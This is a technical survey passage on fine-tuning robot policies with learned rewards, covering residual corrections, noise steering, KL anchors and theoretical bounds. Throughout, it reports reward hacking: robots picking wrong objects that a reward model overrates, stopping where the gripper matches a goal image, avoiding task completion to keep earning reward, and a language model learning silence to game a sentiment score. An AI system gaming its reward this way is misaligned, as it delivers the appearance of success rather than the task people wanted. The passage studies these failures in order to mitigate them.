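Exploration needs care early in training because an untrained correction network produces random corrections. In one of Yuan and colleagues' tasks, inserting a peg with 3 mm of clearance, a robot making random corrections may never succeed or receive any reward. They therefore apply the correction at each step with probability ε, which rises linearly from 0 to 1 over H steps. Iavorskaia and colleagues initialize the network's last layer to zero, so that training starts with no correction. In their easier peg task, this cut the training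 time from 16 minutes to 8.

Many methods mix demonstrations into the replay data. Ankile and colleagues draw half of every training batch from them. Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning from Egocentric Human Video*, do the same and report that this keeps the policy from straying far. In a demonstrated situation, the stored correction is the demonstrator's action minus the base policy's, which is close to zero because the base policy imitates the demonstrator. But as with other uses of replay data, nothing penalizes a larger correction.

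### ResFiT and the human success signal

ResFiT, by Ankile and colleagues, is the best-known recent demonstration of residual training on a physical robot. Its base policy outputs a whole sequence of actions at once, 870 numbers for their robot, and the correction changes only the 29 numbers that make up the current action.

In simulation, ResFiT reached near-perfect success on all five tasks. It learned one of them, placing a lid on a box with two arms, in about 200,000 steps, while an earlier residual method that used PPO needed 40 million.

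The team then trained a wheeled humanoid with two five-fingered hands, entirely in the real world. The first task was to pick up a small woolly ball and put it in a container. Success rose from 14% to 64% after 134 attempts, or about 15 minutes of robot motion. The second was to pass a package from one hand to the other before putting it down. Success rose from 23% to 64% after 343 attempts, or about 76 minutes. The team ran the old and new policies from identical starting positions without telling the evaluator which was which.

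In ResFiT, the reward for each real attempt was 1 if a human operator marked it as a success and 0 otherwise, so a robot that picked up the wrong object would have earned nothing. ResFiT shows that a residual policy can learn quickly from a correct reward. It does not test a learned reward, so it gives little evidence about how the same policy would behave with Robometer's scores.

Liu and colleagues also rely on human labels, because when their robot inserts a plug into a socket, the camera beside the workspace may not show whether the plug is fully in, while a person standing there can see it. A visual reward model that scored images from that camera could miss the same failures. With human labels and occasional human corrections, average success exceeded 95% after 1.5 hours of training.

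Even with a true success signal, a small correction can damage a working policy. Iavorskaia and colleagues ran ResFiT on five precise assembly tasks, starting from 100 demonstrations. The cloned policy alone succeeded in 60% to 92% of trials. After 20 to 45 minutes of ResFiT training, success was 4% on one task and zero on the other four. They were promoting a competing method, and ResFiT might have recovered with more time. Still, freezing the base policy's weights doesn't preserve its skill, because the robot executes the sum of two networks' outputs.

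Freezing the imitation policy may help preserve how a robot does a task. In another of Iavorskaia and colleagues' tasks, the robot had to fit a lid into an opening one edge at a time, since pushing it straight through could damage the parts. A method that trained the whole policy did this correctly in 84% of trials and pushed the lid through in the other 16%. Their residual method did it correctly every time. A reward based only on whether the lid ended up in the opening would have scored both methods at 100%. Both methods started from the same 20 demonstrations and received human help during training, but the residual method also learned directly from the human corrections, so freezing may not explain all of the difference.

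### Steering the noise instead

A learner can also change a diffusion policy's behavior by choosing its starting noise, as Tharwat and colleagues' steering module does. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) calls this method DSRL. The learning algorithm treats the frozen policy as part of the environment, so it only needs to feed noise into the policy and read out an action. It could therefore work with a proprietary model behind a remote interface. In some real-robot tasks, the success rate rose from 20% to 90% in fewer than 50 attempts.

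A residual correction can push the robot in any direction, including into movements the base policy never makes, whereas noise steering can only select among movements the base policy already produces from some noise. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation*, prove that a sufficiently flexible choice of noise can reproduce any distribution of movements at a finite KL divergence from the base policy's, with no extra divergence in the noise itself. (A VLA, or vision-language-action model, is a large policy that takes images and instructions.) So steering can, in principle, produce the exponential tilt exactly.

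That protects against unfamiliar behavior but not against failures the base policy already makes. In the drawer task, the base policy sometimes opens the wrong drawer, so some noise produces that failure. If the reward model gives that outcome a high reward, the learner can find the noise and use it more often, much as Luo and colleagues' selector, running on top of a frozen policy, favored wrong-object failures.

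Lu and colleagues compared noise steering with two alternatives that started from the same policies. The simulated results average the best success rates reached from two starting policies on the same ten-task benchmark. The robot results are averages over four tasks with 40 trials each.

| Method | What training changes | Simulated success | Update time per batch | Real-robot success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
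| Starting policy | Nothing | 45.5% | – | 37.5% |
| Action-AWR | The network that generates movements | 79.4% | 210.2 s | 58.8% |
| RLT | A correction to the finished movement | 81.0% | 111.6 s | 70.0% |
| NSL-AWR | Noise, learned from successful attempts | 79.1% | 1.1 s | 71.3% |
| NSL-SAC | Noise, learned with a critic | 83.5% | 9.9 s | – |

Steering and residual correction performed about equally well, and steering needed far less computation. Both were trained to maximize true task success, so this comparison doesn't show which method is more robust to a flawed reward.

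The robot results leave out NSL-SAC because, in an earlier trial, the robot made unintended contact with the table while learning to place beads. The noise chosen by the algorithm had moved close to its maximum allowed size. The critic rated this noise higher than the noise in the stored attempts, but the estimates also varied more between copies of the critic, which suggests that the algorithm was choosing noise with overestimated values. When Lu and colleagues removed the noise limit in simulation, the best success rate fell from 93.4% to 32.0% for one of the two starting policies.

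DSRL has the same weakness. Its frozen policy learned to turn ordinary Gaussian noise into the demonstrators' movements, and Wagenmaker and colleagues note that other noise may not produce movements that match the demonstrations. Limiting the noise is therefore as important for steering as α is for a residual policy.

### Correcting only where the base policy is uncertain

Dodeja and colleagues allow corrections only when the base policy's uncertainty is high. If the uncertainty u(s) is below a threshold τ, the robot executes the base policy's action unchanged. Otherwise, it adds the correction.

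They tested two measures of uncertainty, the distance from the current situation to the nearest one in the demonstrations and the variance of the actions proposed by an ensemble of base policies. Across simulated tasks with a simple success signal, their method matched or beat the alternatives, including Policy Decorator. They credit this to concentrating exploration on situations where the base policy needs correction.

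The gate's threshold shrinks during training as τ = U · exp(−t/d), where U is its starting value, t is the number of steps so far and d sets how fast it shrinks. With d at 400,000, one of the values used in the paper, the threshold falls to 37% of its starting value after 400,000 steps and to 5% after 1.2 million. Eventually the robot applies the correction almost everywhere. A constant threshold would be a stronger safeguard, but in the paper's tests it kept the policy from improving much on its starting performance.

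This uncertainty indicates how confident the base policy is in its next action, but not whether the reward model will score the result correctly.

Confidence isn't a reliable guide to the policy's mistakes. Two of the simulated datasets contained undirected play, in which people moved kitchen objects around without always completing the task. With the distance measure, the method couldn't outperform the base policy on either dataset, because the demonstrated action could be wrong even in a familiar situation. The ensemble measure worked better on these datasets.

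With a learned reward, the gate could help or hurt. If the base policy confidently moves toward the upper drawer when the instruction names the middle one, the gate blocks the correction while the threshold is high, so training can neither fix nor reinforce the mistake. In an unfamiliar situation, the gate opens and the correction follows the reward. If that situation is also unfamiliar to the reward model, the gate gives the learned reward the most influence where its scores are least reliable. A reward model trained on far more varied data than the policy might still score such situations reliably, but Dodeja and colleagues used success signals from the simulator and had no reason to test this.

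### A reward learned from human video

Verghese and Atkeson trained a residual policy on a learned visual reward. They selected clips whose labels matched the robot's task from Ego4D and Epic Kitchens, two large collections of first-person video. They used existing vision software to locate the relevant object in each clip and track a grid of points across the video. They then trained a network to predict where each point would move in the next frame.

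To score a robot's attempt, the method compares the predicted movement of the object's points with their actual movement:

r_t = Σ max(0, cos φ),

where φ is the angle between the predicted and actual movement of a point, and the sum runs over the points. The software scales the result to between 0 and 1. In this way, the robot earns reward for moving the object as a person would, and its own arm can look nothing like a human hand.

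Verghese and Atkeson cloned the base policy, a diffusion policy, from 10 demonstrations. A Franka arm then practiced each task for 100 attempts, which took 60 to 90 minutes. For comparison, the researchers repeated the training with VIP, an earlier reward model that learned from similar human video and scores an image by its distance from a picture of the goal. Results for the trained policies are averages over three training runs with 20 tests each. The base policy was tested 20 times on each task.

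| Task | Base policy | Trained with VIP | Trained with motion prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Fold a cloth | 45% | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| Wipe a counter | 40% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

The improvements on the first two tasks are large. The gain on the third could be chance, since the base policy's 40% comes from only 8 successes and the runs varied considerably.

The VIP column is more informative about exploitation. Both rewards were tested with the same frozen base policies, residual method and demonstrations in the replay data, but the policies trained with VIP ended up worse than the base policies. The spread between the three cloth-folding runs implies that two of them finished with no successes in 20 tests. In one run, the robot skipped the grasp, moved its gripper to the opposite corner of the cloth, where the gripper appears in the goal picture, and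 stopped there. The residual method's safeguards didn't prevent this. HOLD encouraged the same mistake in its pushing task.

Verghese and Atkeson also found during testing that the robot exploited their reward. Because completing the task ended the episode and every step earned a positive reward, the robot avoided finishing and kept handling the objects. They fixed this by subtracting 1 from the reward, which made it negative at every step. In a made-up example, a robot earns .6 per step and could continue for another 100 steps. With γ = .99, continuing is worth about 38 and finishing is worth 0. After the change, the reward per step is −.4, so continuing is worth about −25 and finishing is better.

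This repair also gave the policy information that the reward model didn't supply. If an episode ends only when the robot actually completes the task, ending the episode also rewards actual success. The robot results therefore don't show how the policy would behave if it were trained on the learned score alone.

The policy may still be able to exploit this reward, because the formula depends on the direction of movement but not its size, and treats backward movement the same as no movement. A robot that rocked the microwave door back and forth could earn reward on every forward swing, however small. The formula should be less likely than Robometer to reward moving the wrong object, provided the vision software picks out the right one. But none of the three tasks, as Verghese and Atkeson describe them, included a similar object that the robot could move by mistake.

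Their main check compared the scores for one successful and one failed attempt at opening the microwave. In the failure, the robot missed the handle but pulled back anyway. Motion prediction gave this no reward because the microwave hadn't moved, while VIP gave it some. This is encouraging, but a single failure can't show how the reward scores the mistakes that become common during training. Scoring all the failed tests before and after training would show this better.

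### How far small corrections can reach

In VIP's cloth-folding run, a small correction changed the whole course of the task. Small corrections add up over an attempt, just as small shifts do under a KL penalty. Suppose the base policy moves the hand up to 2 cm per step and α limits the correction to 10% of that, or 2 mm. If the correction points the same way for 100 steps and the base policy doesn't pull the hand back, the hand ends up 20 cm from where it would have been, which is enough to reach a different drawer.

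If the base policy uses its camera images to remove a fraction k of the displacement at each step, the displacement after n steps is 0.2 · (1 − (1 − k)ⁿ)/k centimeters.

| Share of the displacement that the base policy removes per step | Displacement after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20 cm |
| 1% | 12.7 cm |
| 5% | 4.0 cm |
| 20% | 1.0 cm |

The same 2 mm limit can be almost harmless or almost useless, depending on the base policy. A developer can measure k by pushing the hand off course and timing how quickly the policy brings it back.

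The base policy can also make the displacement worse. If it has learned to open both drawers, a small push may bring the hand close enough to the upper drawer that the base policy heads for it. The base policy then moves the hand to the wrong drawer at full speed, with no further push needed from the correction. If the base policy adds 5% to the displacement at each step, the hand is 9.5 cm off course after 25 steps.

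A bound on each step limits how suddenly the robot can depart from the base policy's action. This makes exploration gentler and keeps a bad update from sending the arm across the workspace in one movement. It does not limit where the hand ends up, which object it touches or how often the robot repeats the base policy's failures. It also does not directly limit force, since a 2 mm shift against a rigid surface can matter more than a 2 cm shift in open air. Ankile and colleagues used separate force limits at the humanoid's wrists.

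## Whether staying close prevents exploitation or slows it

Corrections of 2 mm per step can add up and move the robot's hand to the wrong drawer, so limiting each step doesn't limit the outcome. Limiting the KL divergence from the base policy over whole attempts does limit the outcome, but how much this protects against a particular failure depends mostly on how often the base policy already fails that way.

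### What a KL budget rules out

Sort a policy's attempts into those that show some behavior and those that don't. If the behavior makes up a share p of the base policy's attempts and a share q of the trained policy's, then

KL(π‖π₀) ≥ q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Sorting attempts into two groups discards information about how they differ, so it cannot increase the divergence. The two sides of the inequality are equal when training makes the behavior more common and changes nothing else. Solving for q therefore gives the largest share of attempts that can show the behavior under a given KL budget. The table lists this share for three budgets, each covering a whole attempt.

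| Share under the base policy | 0.1 nats | 0.5 nats | 2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1.2% | 5% | 18% |
| One in a thousand | 3.7% | 13% | 39% |
| 1% | 8% | 22% | 58% |
| 14.1% (the wrong drawer) | 32% | 57% | 100% |

The top row supports the case for prevention. A policy needs 6.2 nats of KL divergence to show a one-in-a-million behavior in half its attempts, and 13.8 to show it every time. If the divergence budget is small, the policy has to behave normally most of the time, however highly the reward model scores the rare behavior.

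The protection improves only slowly as a behavior becomes rarer. For a budget of B nats, the inequality implies that q is at most (B + 0.69)/ln(1/p), which depends on p only through its logarithm. Even a one-in-a-trillion behavior can reach about 8% of attempts within 2 nats, which is far too often if the behavior breaks the robot's wrist.

The bottom row shows that a budget does little against a failure the base policy already makes. In the stacking task, training on Robometer raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%, which requires only about 0.56 nats. A budget small enough to prevent that would also prevent most useful learning, because raising success from 20% to 69% requires just as much.

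A KL limit of any practical size only slows the growth of an exploit that the base policy already produces. It can keep other exploits rare, provided the KL budget is small compared with ln(1/p), where p is the exploit's probability under the base policy.

The 18% in the table is a ceiling, and a bounded reward may not push the policy anywhere near it. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, spells out what the exponential tilt implies for any two samples:

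p\*(x₁)/p\*(x₂) = π₀(x₁)/π₀(x₂) · exp((r(x₁) − r(x₂))/β).

For robot executions with rewards between 0 and 1, the tilt can therefore change this ratio by a factor of at most exp(1/β). In the earlier drawer example, where 1/β = 10, the tilt raised successes from 17% to 61% and wrong-object failures from 14% to 37%. If the base policy also had a one-in-a-million behavior that earned a perfect score of 1, the tilt would make it about 130 times as common, but that is still only one attempt in 7,700. So the penalty would keep this exploit rare, even though it lets the more common wrong-object failures more than double.

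This calculation assumes that training can adjust the probability of each execution separately. Training a neural network can't do that, because the same weights produce every execution. Updates that make ordinary successes more common could also make an odd behavior more common if the two involve similar movements.

### How far the drawer policies moved

Luo and colleagues measured the KL divergence between their fully fine-tuned policies and the starting policies, averaged over decisions. The robot makes 75 decisions per attempt, each from a new camera image. The table tracks the second starting policy during training on either Robometer's score alone or that score multiplied by the small classifier's. Each row averages five training runs, and the changes are in percentage points.

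| Training round | Robometer: nats per decision | Success | Wrong-object failures | Product reward: nats per decision | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 | 0.55 | +3.2 | −0.4 |
| 20 | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 | 1.20 | +8.6 | −0.7 |
| 30 | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 | 1.80 | +12.6 | −1.5 |
| 40 | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 | 2.38 | +15.5 | −0.6 |

Under Robometer, wrong-object failures rose by 1.5 to 2 points for each nat per decision, with no safe range at the start and no sign of leveling off. The early figures are uncertain, since even the final 3.8 has a 95% interval of 3 points on either side. But the trend is steady, and Luo and colleagues conclude that gentler optimization only slows the growth. Stopping at round 10 would have produced few extra wrong-object failures and hardly any extra successes.

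The product reward moved the policy slightly further and produced no more wrong-object failures than before. The result was the same in the main experiments, which began from a policy with no exposure to learned rewards. Over eight runs per reward, policies trained on Robometer ended 2.46 nats per decision from the starting policy, and those trained on the simulator's completion signal ended 2.33 away. Wrong-object failures rose by 10.2 points under Robometer and 1.9 points under the completion signal. Distance from the starting policy is therefore a poor warning sign of exploitation, because learning the task moves the policy about as far as learning to exploit the reward.

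These runs tracked the policy's distance from its starting point but did not penalize it. The training algorithm limited the size of each update, but nothing pulled the policy back toward its starting point, so the results don't show what would have happened with an anchor.

The table is also easy to misread because its figures are per decision. At 2.15 nats per decision, the total is about 161 nats per attempt. A budget of 2 nats per attempt would allow only 0.027 nats per decision, and the policies had reached 17 times that by round 10, so the table contains no measurements within such a budget.

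The two-outcome inequality extends to three outcomes, and it shows that the exploitation required only about 0.03 of the 161 nats. That is the minimum needed to move from the second starting policy's mix of successes, wrong-object failures and other failures to the mix after Robometer training. For the main experiments, the minimum is about 0.09 of 185 nats. The rest could be changes in how the arm moves that don't affect the outcome. In principle, a strong penalty could remove nearly all of the measured movement away from the starting policy and leave the whole rise in wrong-object failures.

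### Two nats on a frozen policy

Luo and colleagues also ran experiments that kept the policy about as close as possible to its starting point. They froze the diffusion policy, fixed 24 sequences of random noise, and trained only a selector that picks which sequence the frozen policy turns into movements. The selector initially chose all 24 equally often.

Two drawer runs used GRPO, a training algorithm that compares the rewards of attempts within small groups. Training also subtracted a penalty for the selector's KL divergence from choosing all options with equal probability. This gave the runs an explicit anchor in addition to a frozen base policy and a bounded reward. The table gives outcomes in 64 test attempts.

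| Selector | Run 1: successes | Run 1: wrong-object failures | Run 2: successes | Run 2: wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Trained on Robometer | 4 | 54 | 4 | 53 |
| Trained on the true outcome | 54 | 1 | 58 | 0 |

Wrong-object failures rose from about one attempt in six to five in six, and most of the original successes disappeared. Meanwhile, Robometer's average score rose from .30 to .79 in one run and from .36 to .78 in the other. Three PPO runs, which used a bonus for varied choices instead of the KL penalty, had similar results. Successes fell from 21 to 7 of 96, and wrong-object failures rose from 19 to 80.

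Across the five Robometer runs, the selectors ended an average of 2.07 nats from choosing equally among the 24 sequences. That is almost the same distance as choosing evenly among only three of them, ln(24/3) = 2.08. The selector chooses once per attempt, so this is the total for the attempt. The total for the fully fine-tuned policies was 161 nats, yet their wrong-object failures rose by only 3.8 points. A single well-placed choice can therefore change the outcome far more than thousands of small changes in movement.

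The penalty in the GRPO runs was weak. Its weight was .04, which would let the selector favor one noise sequence over another by a factor of 12 for every .1 difference in their average scores if training used the raw scores. GRPO also rescales the scores within each group, which usually weakens the penalty further. A heavier penalty would have reduced the damage, but it would also have limited how much the same selector could learn from a correct reward, since its success rate of 54 in 64 with that reward also depended on abandoning most of the 24 sequences.

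Exploitation did not always occur within these limits. Luo and colleagues trained 20 selectors on learned rewards across both tasks and tested them in 29 settings. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of them. With Robometer, they increased in all five drawer settings. With LIV, an older model that scores how closely the last camera image matches the instruction, they increased in none of the six drawer settings but in all four stacking settings with the blue decoy. The constraint was the same in every setting, and the result depended on which of the available behaviors the reward model overrated.

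### Weak and strong optimization

The fine-tuned policies produced more successes and more wrong-object failures, whereas the selectors produced fewer successes. Luo and colleagues explain both results with the exponential tilt. Under weak optimization, successes and wrong-object failures both grow because both outscore the average attempt. Under strong optimization, the low-scoring failures have nearly vanished, so the remaining executions are weighted mainly against each other. The class with the highest scores then comes to dominate, even if its lead is small.

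The second starting policy shows the whole progression. It began with 23.0% successes, 16.6% wrong-object failures and 60.4% other failures. Robometer's average scores were .63 for successes, .70 for wrong-object failures and .34 overall, which implies about .13 for other failures. The table applies the tilt to these averages, ignoring the spread of scores within each class.

| 1/β | KL from the starting policy | Success | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
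|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 23% | 17% | 60% |
| 2 | 0.14 nats | 36% | 30% | 35% |
| 5 | 0.58 nats | 45% | 46% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.94 nats | 40% | 59% | 1% |
| 20 | 1.15 nats | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| 50 | 1.61 nats | 4% | 96% | 0% |

Success rises, peaks near 0.6 nats and then falls sharply, while wrong-object failures rise throughout. These failures nearly triple before success starts to fall as reward rises, the usual sign of overoptimization.

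Robometer scored the main-experiment policy's successes slightly higher on average (.64 against .61), so the policy would not go through such a collapse if only class averages mattered. But individual scores vary, and strong optimization could still push the policy toward a few wrong-object failures with near-perfect scores.

### Whether a KL penalty is early stopping

If the penalty only determines how far the policy moves along this curve, it has the same effect as stopping training early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton tested this in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The work is no longer recent and applies to robots only by analogy, but many later papers start from its findings.

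People's judgments are too expensive to collect in such numbers, so a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for them. It labeled pairs of answers, and those labels trained smaller proxy reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

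R(d) = d · (a − b ln d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The score rises, peaks at ln d = a/b − 1 and then declines. It is back to its starting value at ln d = a/b, where the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their decline came later.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" tested KL penalties of different strengths and found that the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, an effect the paper describes as "akin to early stopping". The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The paper warns that the result could be sensitive to training settings.

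If the same holds for robots, an anchor and an early stop offer the same choice of points along one curve. In the example above, stopping at the highest success rate would leave wrong-object failures at about 46%. An anchor is still more practical because it holds the policy at a chosen distance, so no one has to notice when to stop. But the gold score is a single average, so it would not show a specific failure that grows while the average improves, as usually happens in the drawer task.

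Two later results complicate the comparison. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that PPO's limit on each update, which doesn't penalize total distance, seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, for reasons they couldn't identify. The ring-tracing experiment with PAC-ACT was consistent with this, as the robot found a shortcut once the researchers switched off the limit on successive updates.

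*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested a method that periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. Each stage multiplies the previous policy by exp(r/β), so k stages should end at the same tilt as a single run with a penalty of β/k. The proxy scores were similar, but the true reward was significantly higher with the resets. The path a policy takes during training therefore matters as well as how far it moves. The tilt describes only the final optimum, so it leaves out this effect.

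Gao, Schulman and Hilton also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than picking the best of several answers to reach the same level of optimization, and they advise against comparing methods by KL. They note that some changes increase KL without affecting any reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a great deal and add little KL. The fully fine-tuned drawer policies fit the first description, and the selectors fit the second.

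Developers would like to know in advance where the peak lies. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) frames this as how large a KL budget a given set of preference data can support, and notes that earlier work varied the amount of data without finding a law for it. A budget chosen that way would still describe the average reward, not individual failures.

### Rewards with no ceiling

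*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) raises a seemingly fatal theoretical objection to anchoring. It proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The learned reward is U = V + X, where V is the true value of an execution and X is the model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The proof works by moving a little probability onto extremely high rewards. Suppose the base policy gets a learned reward above t with probability 1/t³, and the trained policy raises that probability to 1/t. The average learned reward then rises by at least about 1, since a 1/t chance of exceeding t contributes at least 1. The KL divergence from the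 base policy is roughly (1/t) · ln(t²). It is about 0.013 nats at t = 1,000 and about 0.00003 at t = 1,000,000.

When the learned reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can gain arbitrarily much reward with almost no KL divergence from the base policy. If the extreme scores come from errors in the learned reward, the true value hardly changes. This isn't possible with a light-tailed reward. For example, if the probability that the reward exceeds t is e^(−t), raising the average reward by one unit requires about 1 nat of KL divergence, however extreme the scores that produce the gain.

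The theorem's main premise does not fit most visual reward models. A success probability or a rescaled grade lies between 0 and 1, so it has no tail, and Kwa and colleagues say that a bounded reward prevents the effect. For rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in average reward to √(KL/2). At a KL of 0.013 nats, the average can rise by at most about 0.08.

A bounded reward gives less protection when the developer sums it over an attempt. The training recipe from Robometer's developers subtracts up to 1 at each step, so the total for a 300-step attempt can be anywhere from −300 to 1. That total is still bounded, but a penalty that works for a reward between 0 and 1 would be negligible against a range of 301. Luo and colleagues rescaled the total to between 0 and 1 before training on it.

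Pinsker's inequality also applies to outcomes, so no failure's share of attempts can rise by more than √(KL/2). A budget of 0.02 nats for a whole attempt therefore keeps every failure, named or unnamed, within 10 percentage points of its starting rate. This guarantee requires no knowledge of the reward model, but it also prevents the success rate from rising by more than 10 points. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same dilemma, in which a penalty strong enough to block exploitation works well only if the reference policy is already good, and a weaker one lets the policy exploit the reward's errors. A starting policy that opens the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts is not good enough for such a tight limit.

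Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty can raise the true value without limit. This theorem does not fit robots either. A task's success rate can't exceed 100%, and more importantly, a visual reward model's errors depend on the outcome. For example, wrong-object failures cause large errors in Robometer.

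Selecting for high scores can fail even when the error averages zero at every level of true value. In one of their counterexamples, the true value V follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. As the score cutoff for keeping an execution rises, nearly all of those kept are mediocre ones with large positive errors, and their average true value goes to 0, the same as with no selection. A reward model that is accurate on clear successes and noisy on half-finished attempts could behave like this, although a ceiling on its scores would weaken the effect.

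Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two language reward models and mostly found light ones. A search for the text that one of the models would score highest found an answer so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the base policy and raise the average reward by less than .03. They suspect that the overoptimization Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured came from a link between the reward model's error and the true value, rather than from heavy tails. For a robot, the premise that error and true value are independent is also the one worth checking, and it can be tested directly by scoring the base policy's labeled attempts with the learned reward.

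### The imitator is not the demonstrator

A developer who anchors a policy to a behavior-cloned one usually hopes to keep it close to what the demonstrators would do. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the anchor doesn't guarantee this. KL divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, so even if the policy is close to the cloned policy and the cloned policy is close to the demonstrators, the policy can still be far from the demonstrators.

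In the drawer task, for example, suppose the demonstrators never open the wrong drawer. The cloned policy opens it in 14.1% of attempts, so the demonstrators' divergence from the cloned policy for this outcome is only −ln(0.859), or 0.15 nats. After training on Robometer, the policy opened the wrong drawer in about 25% of attempts, and its divergence from the cloned policy for this outcome is 0.04 nats. Both divergences are small, but the trained policy's divergence from the demonstrators is infinite because it does something they never do.

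Cohen and colleagues argue that the gap grows in unfamiliar situations. They analyze an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. One such hypothesis is that the demonstrator behaves normally until some new event happens, then switches to a simple strategy that earns high reward. Data from before the event can't rule this out, so the imitator must give it some probability. A trained policy can wait for the event and then follow the strategy. It incurs a penalty for the switch once and almost none afterward. If the imitator gives the switch a 1-in-1,000 chance, the penalty is about 6.9 nats, whether the attempt lasts ten more steps or ten thousand.

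The cost provably depends on how simple the event, the reward and the target score are, not on the amount of demonstration data. More data makes simple new events rarer, but extremely slowly.

In a test of the same idea on a language model, the model played a teacher in a conversation, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model had a KL budget for the entire conversation instead of a fixed penalty, because a fixed penalty either became too weak once the model found a high-scoring strategy or stopped it from learning at all. With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, which the reward model scored as neutral, 0.5. The first few silences used most of the KL budget, after which silence was the natural continuation.

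With 10 nats, the model used the same strategy less consistently. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the original model to the 10-nat version 85% of the time and to the 20-nat version 89%. Longer conversations with the same total budget had at least as high a share of empty replies, even though the average KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track total KL.

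The experiment provides evidence about language models, but several of its conditions also apply to robots. The reward was bounded, so the failure didn't depend on heavy tails. The anchor was an imitator, like a cloned robot policy. A robot could also plausibly incur a large penalty when it first departs from the base policy and little when it repeats the resulting behavior. For example, once its hand has drifted to the upper drawer, the base policy would pull that drawer too.

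The theory's least realistic premise is that the imitator is ideal. A cloned network doesn't weigh hypotheses, and in an unfamiliar position it may be confidently wrong where an ideal imitator would stay uncertain. The penalty for switching to a strategy could therefore be larger than the theory suggests if the network gives that strategy almost no probability, or much smaller if the network happens to favor it. The only way to find out is to test the base policy in unfamiliar positions.

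Cohen and colleagues suggest changing the reference policy rather than replacing KL with another measure of distance. They prove that under a limit on total variation, which measures the largest difference in probability between two policies, only the actions that maximize the reward gain probability, even when the reference is the demonstrator itself. A limit on KL at least rules out behavior that the reference gives zero probability. Their proposed reference is a pessimistic imitator, which considers every plausible model of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask a person for help. A policy that stays close to this reference is at least as close to the demonstrator, provided the true demonstrator is among the plausible models.

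Nobody can compute such an imitator exactly. Several cloned policies could approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse using an ensemble when failure would be catastrophic. Five policies cloned from the same demonstrations might all reach for the wrong drawer, just as reward models with similar training data can all give that mistake a high reward.

### What an anchor has no information about

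Making the reward model more accurate may not prevent these problems. Luo and colleagues cite *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) for the point that a low prediction error doesn't guarantee low regret after training. Regret is the gap between the best achievable true performance and the trained policy's.

This also applies to bounded rewards. In an invented example, the base policy succeeds in 17% of attempts, and the reward model scores these at .9. In one attempt in a thousand, the robot does something useless that the model scores at .95. Every other attempt correctly scores 0. The useless behavior adds less than .001 to the model's average error, but with no anchor and enough training, the policy would do nothing else. Under a KL penalty with 1/β = 10, the behavior reaches about 1% of attempts, and with 1/β = 100 it reaches 47%. The anchor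 limits the exploit here because the behavior is rare under the base policy and scores only slightly higher than success.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, ask when such errors grow during training. They study language models whose reward is 1 if an automated check accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. Call the accepted correct answers G, the accepted wrong ones H and the rejected ones N. For each group, let s be the direction in which changing the network's parameters raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. If training follows the exact gradient of the reward, the share q of wrong answers among the accepted ones grows when

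(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive when updates that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor wrong accepted answers over correct ones. The second is never negative and grows with q, so errors that are already common tend to reinforce themselves. A robot could show a similar pattern if updates that teach it to grip and pull a handle help it more with the upper drawer than with the middle one. The tilt has no such term because it does not account for how a network shares parameters between behaviors.

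Moya and colleagues also prove that no method using only the policy and the checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers. If the labels "correct" and "wrong" were swapped on two accepted answers, every verdict, gradient and training record would stay the same. The method would therefore behave the same way, so any change that helped under one labeling would do harm under the other. The result applies to a KL penalty because the penalty adds no information about correctness. The penalty keeps errors rare only if they are rare in the reference policy and the budget is small, as the two-outcome inequality also implies.

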